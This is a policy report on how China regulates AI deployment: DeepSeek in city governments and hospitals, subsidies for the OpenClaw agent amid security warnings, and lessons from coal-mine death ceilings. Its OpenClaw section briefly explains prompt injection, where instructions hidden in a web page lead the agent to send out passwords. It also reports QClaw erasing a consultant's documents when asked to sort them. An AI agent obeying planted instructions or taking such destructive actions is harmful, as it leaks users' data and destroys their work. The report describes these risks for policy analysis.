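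The drafters added this clause after public comments on the April 2023 draft. The law firm Han Kun wrote in *平衡与发展* (2023) that the clause greatly reduced the burden on developers during research and reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI to make their staff more efficient. There is a good case for exempting both research and internal use. A company could hardly build a model to submit for testing if it needed approval to build one, and an employee who gets a bad draft from a chatbot can usually correct it before anyone else sees it. The case for exempting internal use is weaker when the employee is a doctor in a hurry, or when software acts on the output directly.

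Companies can't always be sure that they qualify for the exemption. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Artificial Intelligence in China*, warns that the phrase "public within the PRC" has "a very wide interpretation". A bank that lets customers use its staff assistant clearly doesn't qualify, and a carmaker that opens one to thousands of independent dealers may not either. The older algorithm filing also applies more widely than the generative AI filing. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in *Legal Landscapes*, it covers suppliers whether their customers are businesses or individuals. A factory's supplier may therefore have completed the algorithm filing even if the factory has filed nothing.

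Some industrial AI is outside the generative AI rules because it doesn't generate anything. A camera that spots cracked welds could help a manufacturer meet the government's industrial AI targets, but it produces no text or images for the public. China's general laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information still apply to such systems, as do ordinary workplace safety rules, but the CAC doesn't test the AI itself.

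### City governments install DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a powerful model that anyone could download and run. On 10 February, Global Times' *Local govt departments in China deploy DeepSeek models to aid govt work* (2025) reported that Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, had installed it on its government network for all departments. By 17 February, at least eight cities had announced that they were using DeepSeek in local government services, according to China Daily. The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025) reported that by 18 February officials in Laibin, a city in the southern region of Guangxi, had been told to "apply artificial intelligence to assist in decision-making, analysis and problem-solving".

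Zhiding, a Chinese technology think tank, counted 72 provincial and city governments that had fully deployed DeepSeek by early March, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*. Beijing's version, which the city promoted as an "AI civil servant", helped businesses register and fill in forms. Guiyang, a provincial capital in the southwest, put DeepSeek into its complaints hotline and its emergency dispatch system, where it could recommend first aid, and a mistake could kill someone.

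Services like Beijing's are open to the public, so the exemption for internal use shouldn't cover them. It is unclear how many cities completed a filing or registration before launching such a service. Shenzhen's government told residents that it had tested its model rigorously and would keep a professional team available around the clock. Testing is better than no testing, but the city was checking its own work only weeks after the model came out.

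Some Chinese experts thought the rush was careless. In *DeepSeek在政务服务应用中的问题与对策*, an article on the news site Huanqiu, the research institute of the Chinese AI company 人民中科 counted more than 100 government bodies using DeepSeek and described a mood of "you've launched it, so I will too". It said that some local governments had spent heavily on the model and the computers to run it without properly assessing what they needed, and that a few had exaggerated the results.

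The number of announcements probably overstates how much officials relied on the model. In *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, the newsletter ChinAI argued that DeepSeek's adoption in China was all three, despite reports that it had spread fast and wide. Shallow use limits the harm that an untested model can do. The Jamestown Foundation found no widespread reports of outages or failures in government services by late March 2025. But that was only a few weeks after most of the launches, and individual errors, such as wrong advice to a resident about a permit, are unlikely to make the news.

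The State Council didn't set its 70% target until August 2025, so the target can't have caused this rush. Local officials were copying one another and responding to general encouragement from above, including the central government's annual work report that March, which promoted AI Plus. A target might still make unreviewed systems spread faster, since officials who chose to wait would have to explain missing it.

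### The guidelines of October 2025

On 10 October 2025, about six weeks after the State Council published its AI Plus policy, the CAC and the NDRC issued *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) for government departments. The guidelines addressed many of the problems that critics had described in the spring.

For general tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents, departments should adopt only "market-tested" models that have completed a filing. Provinces may run models centrally and share them with the governments below. Counties should "in principle" use the models and computing power of the government above them instead of building their own. This saves money, and counties with no AI specialists don't have to judge a model's safety by themselves. But a fault in a province's shared model could affect every county at once.

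The two agencies also want AI to stay in a "supportive" role. Departments that use it to answer the public or help with paperwork must enforce a procedure for reviewing the content. The measures the agencies suggest include manual review, automatic filters, and checking one model's answer against another's. A department could therefore follow the guidelines without having a person read every answer.

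The passage most relevant to deployment targets is a warning against "digital formalism", which in Chinese politics means using technology for show. Departments are to avoid the "blind pursuit of technological leadership", building systems without prior review, and "forced or ineffective usage". The NDRC coordinates the spread of AI through AI Plus, and it evidently knew that officials might make people use AI just to look successful. Few other policies in the programme address this risk so directly.

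Oddly, the guidelines' requirement to use a filed model is clearest for the least dangerous work. For specialised tasks such as law enforcement and predicting market risks, departments may train their own models on expert knowledge and their own data, and the passage on these models doesn't require a filing. There is a practical reason for this. A general chatbot may be bad at such work, and the CAC's content test would show little about whether a model can spot a fraudulent company. But a wrong answer in law enforcement could harm someone much more than a badly written letter would.

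Local governments are considering many such uses. The southeastern city of Xiamen has published a list of over 100 proposed uses of AI, which CSET translated. Most are harmless, such as catching errors in paperwork or helping teachers grade assignments, but several district governments want to use AI for surveillance. If a system wrongly marks a resident as suspicious, they may never learn that AI was involved.

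The CAC and the NDRC want all government models tested thoroughly before launch, including their algorithms, their output and any weaknesses attackers could exploit. That would fill much of the gap if departments did it well. But the two agencies call the document a "basic reference". They set no pass mark or penalty, and they don't require anyone outside the government to do the testing. A department that is behind on its adoption figures would therefore decide whether its own product was ready.

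The Beijing Lawyers Association went further later that month. Its non-binding guide for government AI projects, *政务领域人工智能技术合作合规指南* (2025), advises departments and their contractors to use a model that has passed a security assessment and completed a generative AI filing, with no exception for specialised work. The model contract in the appendix has a space for the filing number and calls for an expert review, a trial run and a final acceptance check. But the product also passes if the department doesn't organise the acceptance check, or doesn't object within a reasonable time after it. This protects contractors from clients who never reply, but it also lets an overworked department approve an AI system without checking it.

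### Civil servants who build their own agents

Government offices are installing agents as well as models. Agents count toward the State Council's 70% target, and the October guidelines encourage departments to explore them. In December 2025, Peking University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, published *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), a report on agents in government. They found many scattered trials but little use at scale.

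Longgang, the district that installed DeepSeek in February 2025, now has a platform on which civil servants can build agents for their own work. This fits the rule against separate local models, because many agents can share one model. An office can test one model thoroughly, but reviewing hundreds of small agents is harder, because each may have different instructions and access to different records. A model that is harmless when it summarises meetings could be dangerous in an agent that can reject benefits applications.

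In July 2026 the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards issued guidelines for any organisation that deploys agents. According to DLA Piper, they advise organisations to use filed models, give each agent as little access as possible, decide in advance which risky actions need confirmation, and keep a register of agents. They also recommend watching for unapproved agents, apparently because the committee expected employees to install agents on their own, as many did with OpenClaw that year. The guidelines are sensible and cover risks that the filing test largely ignores, but they are voluntary.

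### Hospitals moved just as fast

Hospitals adopted DeepSeek at about the same time as city governments. At least 300 in China were using its models for diagnosis and medical decision support by early March 2025, according to The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025). Other counts, which cover different dates and kinds of hospital, are lower. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025), a comment published that April, covered nearly 90 large hospitals. In February, a media tally cited by the AI Incident Database counted close to 100 hospitals that had announced plans to use AI models, from DeepSeek or others.

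If the count of 300 is right, hospitals and local governments together had installed DeepSeek more than 370 times in about a month. By the end of that March, more than a year and a half after its rules took effect, the CAC had accepted only 346 generative AI services in total. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how many official tests the CAC would have needed to run if it had reviewed each installation, although many hospitals installed copies of one model, while each filing covers a separate service.

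In April 2025, four medical researchers published a commentary in the American medical journal JAMA that asked whether hospitals were adopting DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". One of them was Wong Tien Yin, the founding head of Tsinghua University's medical schools. The four warned that DeepSeek could produce false but plausible answers and that doctors might rely on it too much. More careful doctors would have to check its output when they were short of time. Many hospitals ran the model on their own computers to keep patient data private, which made each one responsible for its own security.

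Hospitals were under pressure from "social media discourse" to adopt DeepSeek, according to researchers cited by the Taipei Times (2025). A hospital that was slow to announce an AI model risked looking backward. The same pressure led city governments to adopt AI, and it did not require a national target.

The best evidence on how hospitals tested DeepSeek comes from Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*. They searched the websites and social media accounts of China's top 100 hospitals and found 58 deployments in 48 of them. The first deployment was on 10 February 2025, and within a month there were 37 deployments in 33 hospitals. Only two studies of DeepSeek's performance in health care were published before April, so most of these hospitals deployed it with almost no published evidence of how well it worked.

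| What hospitals disclosed | Deployments, out of 58 |
|---|---|
| Use in making diagnoses | 35 |
| Use in recommending treatment or medicines | 23 |
| A test before deployment | 21 |
| Results of that test | 13 |
| Any risks of the model | 5 |
| How they carried out the test | 0 |

The results that hospitals did publish look suspiciously good. Hospitals reported that DeepSeek's diagnoses were right 90% to 100% of the time, while independent studies that compared its diagnoses with known answers found 62% to 89%. For treatment recommendations, hospitals reported 85% to 95%, and the studies found 64% to 87%. Some of the difference may be real, because a hospital can adapt the model to its own records and use it for a narrow task. But hospitals also chose the cases and had a reason to publicise good scores. None of the studies tested a model that a hospital had deployed.

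Some hospitals may have tested their models without saying so, so the true share that ran tests could be well above 21 in 58. Jiang and colleagues doubt that many tested their models thoroughly in the little time they had. They also note that doctors may not use an installed model much, and they didn't measure whether the models had harmed any patients. They sampled leading hospitals, which probably have more experts to run tests than county hospitals do.

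These systems also had benefits. An account in the AI Incident Database describes a doctor who was furious when a patient used DeepSeek to question his treatment. He looked up the medical guidelines to prove the patient wrong and found that they had changed. The comment on 90 hospitals cites a fortyfold increase in the efficiency of patient follow-up. Where doctors are scarce, a model that is right 80% of the time could be better than what patients have now, depending on which cases it gets wrong and whether a doctor notices.

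A later review by Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek often performed about as well as commercial rivals, but that its results varied between specialties and that most of the evidence was low-quality and came from simulations. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* examined 20 of the highest-ranked hospitals and found that they mostly ran the model on their own servers, which protects patients' privacy but also makes the systems hard for outsiders to test.

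### Where medical device approval begins

Besides the CAC, China's medical products regulator could also check a hospital's AI, because it approves medical devices, including software. *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* lists official evaluation criteria for software that uses deep learning to help doctors make decisions. For diagnosis, device approval should be a much better check than a generative AI filing, because the maker has to show that the product works for its medical purpose.

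Whether a language model needs this approval depends largely on what data it analyses. Under principles the regulator issued in 2021, software counts as a medical device if it mainly analyses data from a medical device, such as a CT scan, for a medical purpose. Such software falls into the strictest of three classes if it recommends a diagnosis or treatment and its algorithm isn't yet well proven. Software that works from a patient's description of their symptoms, or from the written conclusions of a test report, doesn't count as a medical device.

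A program that looks for tumours in lung scans needs approval. Under the 2021 principles, a language model that reads a radiologist's written conclusion and suggests what to do next could be used without approval, even though its advice might affect the patient just as much. If only the hospital's doctors use the model, it could also be used without a generative AI filing.

This distinction made more sense when software that worked from text was mostly used to organise records. It lets a hospital and its supplier describe a product as a documentation aid even if doctors start asking it for diagnoses. A surgeon at one Shenzhen hospital said an internal memo told staff that DeepSeek was for research. It is unclear whether that description was accurate or just convenient for the hospital.

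Wong told The Wire China that the whole chain of training, evaluating, testing and monitoring medical AI "has not been clearly defined". Jiang and colleagues similarly found that China's rules mostly bind the companies that provide AI and place few direct duties on the hospitals that install it. They want regulators to require hospitals to validate their models and publish the results, and they want an independent body to check those results.

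### Services that should have filed and didn't

The exemption doesn't protect a company that offers an unfiled chatbot to the public. In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, and services that had skipped filing or registration were among its first targets. By June the CAC had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, agents and other AI products. In the 2026 campaign, it had dealt with more than 14,000 by July. The increase could mean that more companies were breaking the rules or that officials were looking harder. Both totals include products targeted for reasons unrelated to filing, such as tools for making fake nude images.

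The CAC sometimes publishes cases as a warning. On 16 September 2025 it released ten, covering network security, personal information and AI. One involved a technology company in Zhejiang province and the safety assessment required by the deep synthesis rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China published typical network security cases*. Providers have to do that assessment themselves, so they can be punished for skipping it even if their product hasn't visibly hurt anyone. That makes the duty to assess more credible than if officials acted only after a scandal.

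DLA Piper lists the penalties regulators can impose on a company they catch as warnings, suspension of the service or the business licence, blocking and blacklisting. For a small developer, losing its place in the app stores would probably be worse than a modest fine. But deterrence also depends on the chance of getting caught, and nobody has published an estimate of how many unfiled services the CAC misses.

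### Can action after launch make up for missing review?

Enforcement after launch has an advantage over the filing test because officials can see how people use a product. Complaints to the CAC's public reporting platform could show, for example, that a companion app encourages teenagers to stay up all night talking to it. Enforcement works best for public products whose faults are easy to recognise, such as apps that make fake nudes.

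It works much less well for the systems the exemption covers. Suppose a model gives doctors a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 uses, and each hospital uses it 500 times a day. One hospital would get a dangerous answer about every 20 days, and its managers might blame each one on a tired doctor, if they heard about it at all. Across 300 hospitals, there would be 15 dangerous answers a day. These numbers are invented, but they show how a fault that is hard to notice at any one hospital could be obvious in national figures.

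A public app with the same error rate and 50,000 conversations a day would produce 5 dangerous answers a day, all from one company. If officials removed it after two months, users would already have received about 300. A test before launch could prevent all of them if it found the fault, but the standard sample of 1,000 questions would have only about a one in ten chance of including one such failure.

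Someone would have to collect reports from many hospitals to notice the pattern, and would need the power to make all of those hospitals change the model or stop using it. Jiang and colleagues recommend that hospitals set up error-reporting systems. The October 2025 guidelines already tell government departments to monitor accuracy, gather user feedback and report safety incidents. Hospitals need the same arrangement at least as much, and it would have to cover near misses, because a system that recorded only injuries would miss the dangerous answers that doctors catch in time.

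## What happened when cities subsidised an AI agent that central agencies warned about?

In March 2026, several Chinese districts offered to subsidise the use of OpenClaw, a free AI agent, the same week central agencies warned that attackers could easily take control of it. Anyone could download the software, so it reached users without Chinese officials testing it first. Two months later, three central agencies published a policy on agents. They promised stricter controls in sensitive industries, but created no new filing procedure and also wanted more people to use agents.

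### What OpenClaw does

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released OpenClaw in November 2025 as open-source software, which anyone can copy and change. It runs on the user's own computer. Gordon (2026) explains in *‘Raise a lobster’* that OpenClaw isn't itself an AI model. The user chooses a model from an AI company, and OpenClaw supplies instructions for breaking a goal into smaller tasks, connections to email and other programs, and a memory of what it has already done.

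Suppose someone asks OpenClaw to tidy an inbox. OpenClaw passes the request and the emails to the model, the model proposes deleting a message, and OpenClaw deletes it. The model then uses the result to choose the next step. If the agent misunderstands the request, the user may lose an email, rather than just get a bad answer as they would from a chatbot.

Attackers can also exploit this access by hiding instructions in a web page. When the agent reads the page, it may follow the instructions as if they came from the user and send out passwords. One researcher called the combination of private data, untrusted content and outside communication a "lethal trifecta", according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

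### A warning in February and a rush in March

MIIT gave the first official warning on 5 February, a date reported in VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat*. The ministry had found people running OpenClaw with weak security settings. It told organisations to check what they had exposed to the public internet and to control who could log in. StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw’s Security Risks* reports that the ministry didn't ban the software.

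A month later, on 6 March, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install OpenClaw on their laptops. Freelance engineers charged 500 yuan (about $72) to install it on-site, and also charged to remove it. Users referred to running the software as "raising a lobster", after its red logo. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, MiniMax and others quickly released their own versions or rented out servers to run it.

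Shenzhen's Longgang district published its draft subsidies the next day, so they can't have caused that queue. But some public bodies were already promoting the software. A research centre under the city's health commission had just trained thousands of people to use it as part of its AI Plus strategy, according to The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns*. That same weekend, Futian, another Shenzhen district, launched its own version for government work, according to China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026).

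### What the districts offered

Longgang District's officials presented their ten draft measures, *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* (2026), as a way to carry out AI Plus. The district would subsidise "lobster service zones" that install OpenClaw for free. It would also pay up to 40% of what a company spent on buying or building an OpenClaw system, capped at 2 million yuan a year. Gordon describes Longgang's largest offer, 10 million yuan, as a grant, but in the district's text it is an equity investment, which would give the investor a share of the company.

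The draft set no security conditions on any of this money, although MIIT had issued its warning a month earlier. The district's revised AI measures do attach a condition to funding, offering up to 500,000 yuan for each model that completes a generative AI filing.

Wuxi's High-Tech Zone, near Shanghai, followed on Monday 9 March with twelve draft measures. The largest payment was up to 5 million yuan for technical breakthroughs in areas such as robots and smart inspection (Cang, 2026, *Wuxi High-Tech Zone launches supportive policies for OpenClaw project*). The zone also offered 500,000 yuan for industrial models that complete a national filing. A Xinhua round-up describes this draft and one from Changshu, a smaller city in the same province.

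| Draft | Support for free installation | Support for companies using agents | Security terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang | A subsidy of unstated size | Up to 40% of project costs, at most 2 million yuan a year | None |
| Wuxi High-Tech Zone | Full costs, up to 1 million yuan | 20% of purchases for selected projects, up to 2 million yuan | A compatibility certificate, and limits on what cloud versions can access |
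| Changshu | Up to 3 million yuan | Up to 30% of manufacturing project costs, at most 1 million yuan a year | A certification service for add-ons |

Wuxi's terms show that a local government could promote the software while restricting it. Cloud platforms would have to give each agent only the access it needed, keep it out of folders with sensitive data and hold regular attack drills. These precautions are useful against the problems MIIT had described. The compatibility certificate is less useful because it concerns whether OpenClaw works with Chinese hardware and software. An agent could pass and still delete the wrong files.

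Changshu planned to support add-on certifiers based on how many add-ons they handled and how well. Certification is a good idea because many of the dangers come from add-ons, but rewarding volume could encourage certifiers to rush.

According to Cheng's *China's OpenClaw push* (2026), six districts published nearly identical draft measures within a week. Beijing and Shanghai offered no subsidies specifically for OpenClaw. Longhua, also in Shenzhen, went above Longgang's maximum with a draft offering up to 20 million yuan for key agent projects, described in Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026). The districts were evidently competing for the same start-ups, and a district that waited for a security review could have lost them to its neighbours.

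### Warnings and free computing in the same week

On 10 March, China's national computer emergency team called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile". It warned that an attacker who found a way in could easily gain full control of the system (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*). The team advised users to strengthen network controls, be strict about where plugins came from and install security updates.

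The next day, MIIT's vulnerability database issued "six dos and six don'ts", reported in Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026). These included using official updates and limiting the agent's permissions. Both agencies told people how to use OpenClaw more safely, but neither told the public to stop using it.

The government was stricter about its own computers. Bloomberg, in a report carried by The Star, cited people who had heard about notices warning state firms, government agencies and the largest banks not to install OpenClaw on office devices. Some employees couldn't install it even on personal phones that used the office network. Other notices only required prior approval. Several organisations had to report existing installations for checks and possible removal. The Wire China later wrote that regulators had banned employees of state firms and agencies from deploying the software,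 but Bloomberg's account suggests that the rules varied.

Adoption in finance was just as uneven. Bank staff said that internal networks strictly limited such agents, while some brokerages were trying OpenClaw for reports and trading research, according to *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026). Some companies were cautious without waiting for a regulator. The chairman of Chery, a large carmaker, told staff to hold off until they'd had training.

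Central agencies were worried about how people set up OpenClaw, but state support for using it extended beyond the districts. On the day MIIT's database published its advice, the National Supercomputing Internet, a state-backed computing platform, offered each OpenClaw user 10 million free tokens, the units of text that AI models process. The offer lasted two weeks and was followed by a discounted price of 0.1 yuan per million tokens, according to China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom*.

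### Why the filing system didn't settle it

Someone who downloads OpenClaw and runs it at home isn't providing a service to the public, so the generative AI rules don't require a filing. The user doesn't have to download it through a Chinese app store, which could ask for a filing number. If the user connects a Chinese model, its developer has probably filed it, but the filing test covers what the model writes, not what it does when it controls a computer.

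Tencent and MiniMax offer QClaw and MaxClaw to the public, so under Han Kun's broad reading of the rules, these products would need at least a registration. But regulators wrote the rules with chatbots and image generators in mind and didn't specify how to treat a tool that produces little text and mostly moves files.

In March 2026, no Chinese regulation specifically covered software like OpenClaw or settled who is responsible for an agent's actions, according to The Star's *China’s OpenClaw frenzy tests Xi’s approach to regulate AI*. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, said adoption was outpacing regulators, who usually respond very quickly. According to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, Wang Xinrui, a lawyer at Shihui Partners, later suggested addressing typical risks with narrow laws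 because AI products change so fast.

The filing test could be extended to agents, but officials would have to test them differently. They could give an agent a computer full of dummy files, ask it to do routine work and count how often it deleted something it shouldn't or obeyed a hidden instruction. The result would depend on the model, the add-ons and the permissions, and an OpenClaw user can change all three. Officials who certified one combination would learn little about the others, so limits on what an agent can access or change are probably more useful than a single test before launch.

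### What went wrong for users

The clearest account of harm comes from a consultant in Shanghai, surnamed Luo, who told The Wire China that he asked QClaw to sort his files into two folders. It permanently erased dozens of documents, including reports he had written for clients.

Other users reported that their agents had disclosed personal information or company finances to strangers, or had run up large bills while working in the background. Liao and Chen repeat a developer's story about a friend who exposed his browser to the internet while using OpenClaw and later found fraudulent charges on his credit card. The story is second-hand, and the fraud may have had another cause.

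These accounts show that the warnings were about real problems, but not how common those problems were. The evidence on add-ons is more systematic. Researchers at Snyk, an American security company, found critical security problems in 13% of the add-ons on two popular sites. A user who picked five at random would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one with such a problem. Users don't pick at random, though, and the most popular add-ons may be safer or may attract more attackers.

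### What became of the guidance and the subsidies

Later in March, the Ministry of State Security warned that criminals could use hijacked agents for fraud and disinformation, and the cyberspace authorities published a list of best practices. On 31 March, the national cybersecurity standards committee issued a draft guide to installing, configuring, using and removing agents like OpenClaw. But MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026) notes that the draft excluded commercial systems. The draft might therefore not have applied to QClaw, the product Luo blamed for his lost files.

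The committee's July guidelines for organisations are voluntary, like most of the official advice on OpenClaw. Voluntary advice can still work if a large employer makes it a company rule, but someone who installed the software at a pop-up event may never read it.

Longgang district took comments on its draft subsidy measures until 6 April and planned for them to last three years. It is unclear whether the final version added security conditions, or how much money any of the districts paid out.

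By August, local governments were promoting the "token economy", businesses that sell or use AI computing by the token. *South China's Guangdong launches first 'token loan'* (Chen, 2026) reports that Guangzhou's Haizhu district again required a completed filing for its subsidy for running models. However, the filing procedure was not designed for agents.

Tencent announced in September that it would close QClaw on 24 December 2026, citing a business adjustment, according to TechWeb's *腾讯版小龙虾QClaw将停止运营* (2026). Tencent sold several overlapping agent products, so the closure isn't good evidence that safety problems or regulators forced Tencent to close QClaw.

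### Do the May 2026 Opinions create new duties?

On 8 May, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. The Opinions set out work for government bodies, including on standards, security tools and 19 typical uses of agents, from factories to courts. They don't create a new filing requirement or a duty that a company could break.

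In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and other regulators are to decide which uses to permit and apply measures such as filing, testing and recalls "in accordance with laws", according to a full translation published by the newsletter Geopolitechs. The three agencies didn't list the sectors, describe a procedure, set a start date or specify a penalty. Some accounts make the policy framework sound more like a regulation. *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, the comment Geopolitechs published with the translation, states less conditionally that sensitive sectors "will face filing requirements, testing, product recalls" and supervision by several authorities.

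China Policy similarly describes agents as "barred" from using human-like behaviour to spread harmful values. In the translation, the agencies call for preventing this, in an item about speeding up research into policies, regulations and ethical norms. That could lead to a ban but doesn't impose one.

The Opinions could still matter a great deal. The agencies want to distinguish between decisions only a user may make, decisions an agent may make with permission, and decisions it may make alone. If regulators turned this into a rule, an agent might have to ask before permanently deleting a file. The agencies also support mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public security, which would bind companies once issued.

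For uses they consider lower-risk, such as office work, the agencies plan to rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. That is reasonable for an agent that drafts meeting notes, but office work also includes sorting a consultant's files. The danger depends at least as much on what an agent can delete or send as on the industry where it is used.

The Opinions don't mention the 70% target, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) official who explained them to the press did. In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), the official called the Opinions a concrete measure for carrying out AI Plus, repeated the 2027 goal for devices, agents and similar applications, and named privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as risks. Wang Xinrui read the timing as an effort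 to make progress towards the target in an intermediate year. The CAC was therefore helping to promote agents while it was still working out how to regulate them.

The agencies also promised indicators for the development of agents. If these measure only how many agents people use, local officials will have another adoption figure to increase. Indicators that also covered lost data and unauthorised actions would give them a reason to care about safety.

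### Did the subsidies outrun review, or was this the plan?

One explanation is that local incentives moved faster than safety review. Longgang offered money without security conditions a month after MIIT's warning, and other districts followed, either before the emergency team issued its alert or within days of it. China had no test for a downloaded agent, so the subsidies encouraged people to use the software before regulators had built one, rather than making an existing test less thorough.

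The other explanation is that China deliberately spreads a technology first and tightens the rules once problems appear. Geopolitechs describes the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". Brian Tse, who founded the Beijing-based AI safety organisation Concordia AI, told The Wire China that spreading AI models and applications was the country's core strategy. The free tokens, the decision to advise ordinary users instead of stopping them, and the May Opinions all fit this explanation.

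The first explanation seems better for March and the second for May. The hurried alerts and inconsistent notices look more improvised than planned. By May, central officials had seen the problems and chose to keep promoting agents while they developed controls. This approach can work when failures are visible and reversible, since regulators learn from real use and people can restore their files from a backup. It is much riskier for agents that control industrial equipment or approve loans, because an early failure could injure someone or go unnoticed for years. The Opinions list manufacturing and credit approval among the uses to develop and set no deadline for the safety rules.

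## What have targets done to safety in China's mines and railways?

China's coal mines became far safer after the government began to judge officials partly on whether deaths stayed within set limits, and most of that improvement is probably real. But officials and mine owners also hid deaths to stay within the limits. In the late 1990s, before the limits existed, more miners died when provincial governments controlled both the large state mines and their inspectors.

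The evidence from the railways is thinner. It comes mainly from one disaster, the 2011 high-speed train collision near Wenzhou, which involved badly designed signalling equipment that had got through the railway ministry's procurement process.

### When provinces ran the mines

In March 1998, China's central government handed its 94 key state coal mines to the provinces. The mines were losing money, and the government hoped the provinces would make them profitable. The provinces received the mines' taxes and took over safety supervision. In February 2001, the central government took back safety supervision but left management with the provinces.

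Jia and Nie (2011), in *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, used this reversal to study what happens when a local government profits from the mines it inspects. They compared death rates at these mines in 22 provinces from 1995 to 2005, when an average of about 2.5 miners died for every million tons of coal. After allowing for each province's usual level and trend, they found about 1.2 more deaths per million tons in the three years of provincial control, an increase of about half the average, although the estimate is imprecise.

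Their explanation is collusion. In their model, a mine can dig safely or bribe the local government to let it use a cheaper, more dangerous method. The local government keeps a share of the taxes on the extra coal, so it gains more from a dangerous mine when that share is larger. Both sides lose if an accident happens and someone exposes it. A 2001 case in Nandan County looks much like this. After a flood killed 81 miners, local officials helped the mine's owner cover it up. The head of the county had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes over the previous two years.

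Jia and Nie couldn't observe bribes across the country, so they looked at where each province's deputy governor for safety was born. They assumed that a native of the province would have more local connections and find it easier to collude. During the years of provincial control, mines had 4 to 5 more deaths per million tons under native deputy governors, when the average was 3.3. The gap didn't exist before 1998 and mostly disappeared after 2001.

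This is better evidence than the overall rise in deaths because it compares provinces in the same years. A national recession could explain why deaths rose everywhere, but not why they rose so much more under native officials. Birthplace is still a crude measure of collusion. Jia and Nie also found fewer deaths where publishers printed more newspapers per person, which fits the idea that exposure discourages collusion, but that result was weaker in some of their tests.

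Death rates were lower where coal output was greater, so the data don't support the simple claim that pressure for more coal kills miners. That pressure can still be deadly in a particular mine. Before a gas explosion killed 32 miners in Henan province in 2010, gas had been above the permitted level for 22 hours and managers had ignored the warning. But the national pattern suggests that who controlled the inspectors, and what those people stood to gain, mattered more than pressure for output.

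### The death ceilings

In 2004, the central government gave every province "death ceilings", annual limits on accidental deaths, with separate ceilings for coal mines, railways, roads, fires and several other categories. The national goal for the first year was to cut deaths by 2.5%. Provinces had to report their deaths every quarter, and the People's Daily printed the figures next to the ceilings. An official whose province exceeded a ceiling could lose a promotion.

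In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, Fisman and Wang (2017) collected these figures for 2005 to 2012. Reported deaths fell by about 45% over the period, which looks like a great success. Fisman and Wang then divided each province's deaths by its ceiling, so a ratio of 1 meant that deaths exactly equaled the ceiling.

Many provinces finished the year just under the ceiling, and very few finished just over it. Nobody can control accidents precisely, so if officials had only been trying to prevent them, the two results should have been about equally common. The gap appeared in every category, including coal and railways. In most categories there was no sign of it at the end of September, so it must have arisen in the last three months of the year, when officials could see how close they were to the ceiling. It was smaller for fires and for accidents that killed three or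 more people, which are harder to hide or relabel.

Road deaths show how relabelling could work. A crash victim's death counted as a road death only if it happened within seven days, so an official near the limit on road deaths had a reason to keep a badly injured person alive until the eighth day. Good hospital care might occasionally save someone, but often it would only delay the death until it no longer counted as a road death.

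Fisman and Wang couldn't tell how much of the 45% decline was real. The break at the ceiling doesn't show this either. If a province has a ceiling of 100 and 104 people die, officials who hide 5 of those deaths will produce this kind of break but lower the reported total by only about 5%.

The hiding could build up, though, because a province's reported deaths in one year strongly affected its ceiling for the next. A province that hid 5 deaths would tend to get a lower ceiling and might then need to hide more. Even so, if the true number of deaths had stayed the same and reporting had been complete in 2005, the provinces would have been hiding 45 of every 100 deaths by 2012. Hiding that many would be a lot, but possible, since nearly 80% of the total was road deaths. China's reported road death rate in 2005 was only about half the American one, which suggests that many deaths were missing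 from the start.

Some provinces went further and adopted "no safety, no promotion" rules, which made local officials' careers depend on staying within local ceilings. Fisman and Wang estimated that these rules cut the chance of exceeding a ceiling by about 10 percentage points, from 19%. The estimate is noisy, and the drop could mean either that local officials worked harder on safety or that they became more willing to help their superiors adjust the numbers.

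Provinces that met their economic growth targets were also more likely to stay under their death ceilings. If the figures are accurate, this suggests that officials didn't have to choose between growth and safety. But the same pattern could appear if some provinces were better than others at reporting figures that met their targets, whether or not the figures were true. Outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis for later years because the authorities stopped publishing the data after 2012.

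### What happened to the hidden deaths

In *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups*, Yang, Krul and Sims (2022) searched official investigations, court judgments and news reports and found 180 coal mine accidents that someone had tried to conceal. These accidents killed 1,053 people. In 85% of cases the culprits tried to hide the whole accident, and in the rest they admitted to the accident but underreported the deaths.

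The size of the reported toll matters because it determines who investigates:

| Deaths | Official class | Who investigates |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 | Normal | County government |
| 3 to 9 | Major | Prefecture government |
| 10 to 29 | Serious | Provincial government |
| 30 or more | Special serious | State Council |

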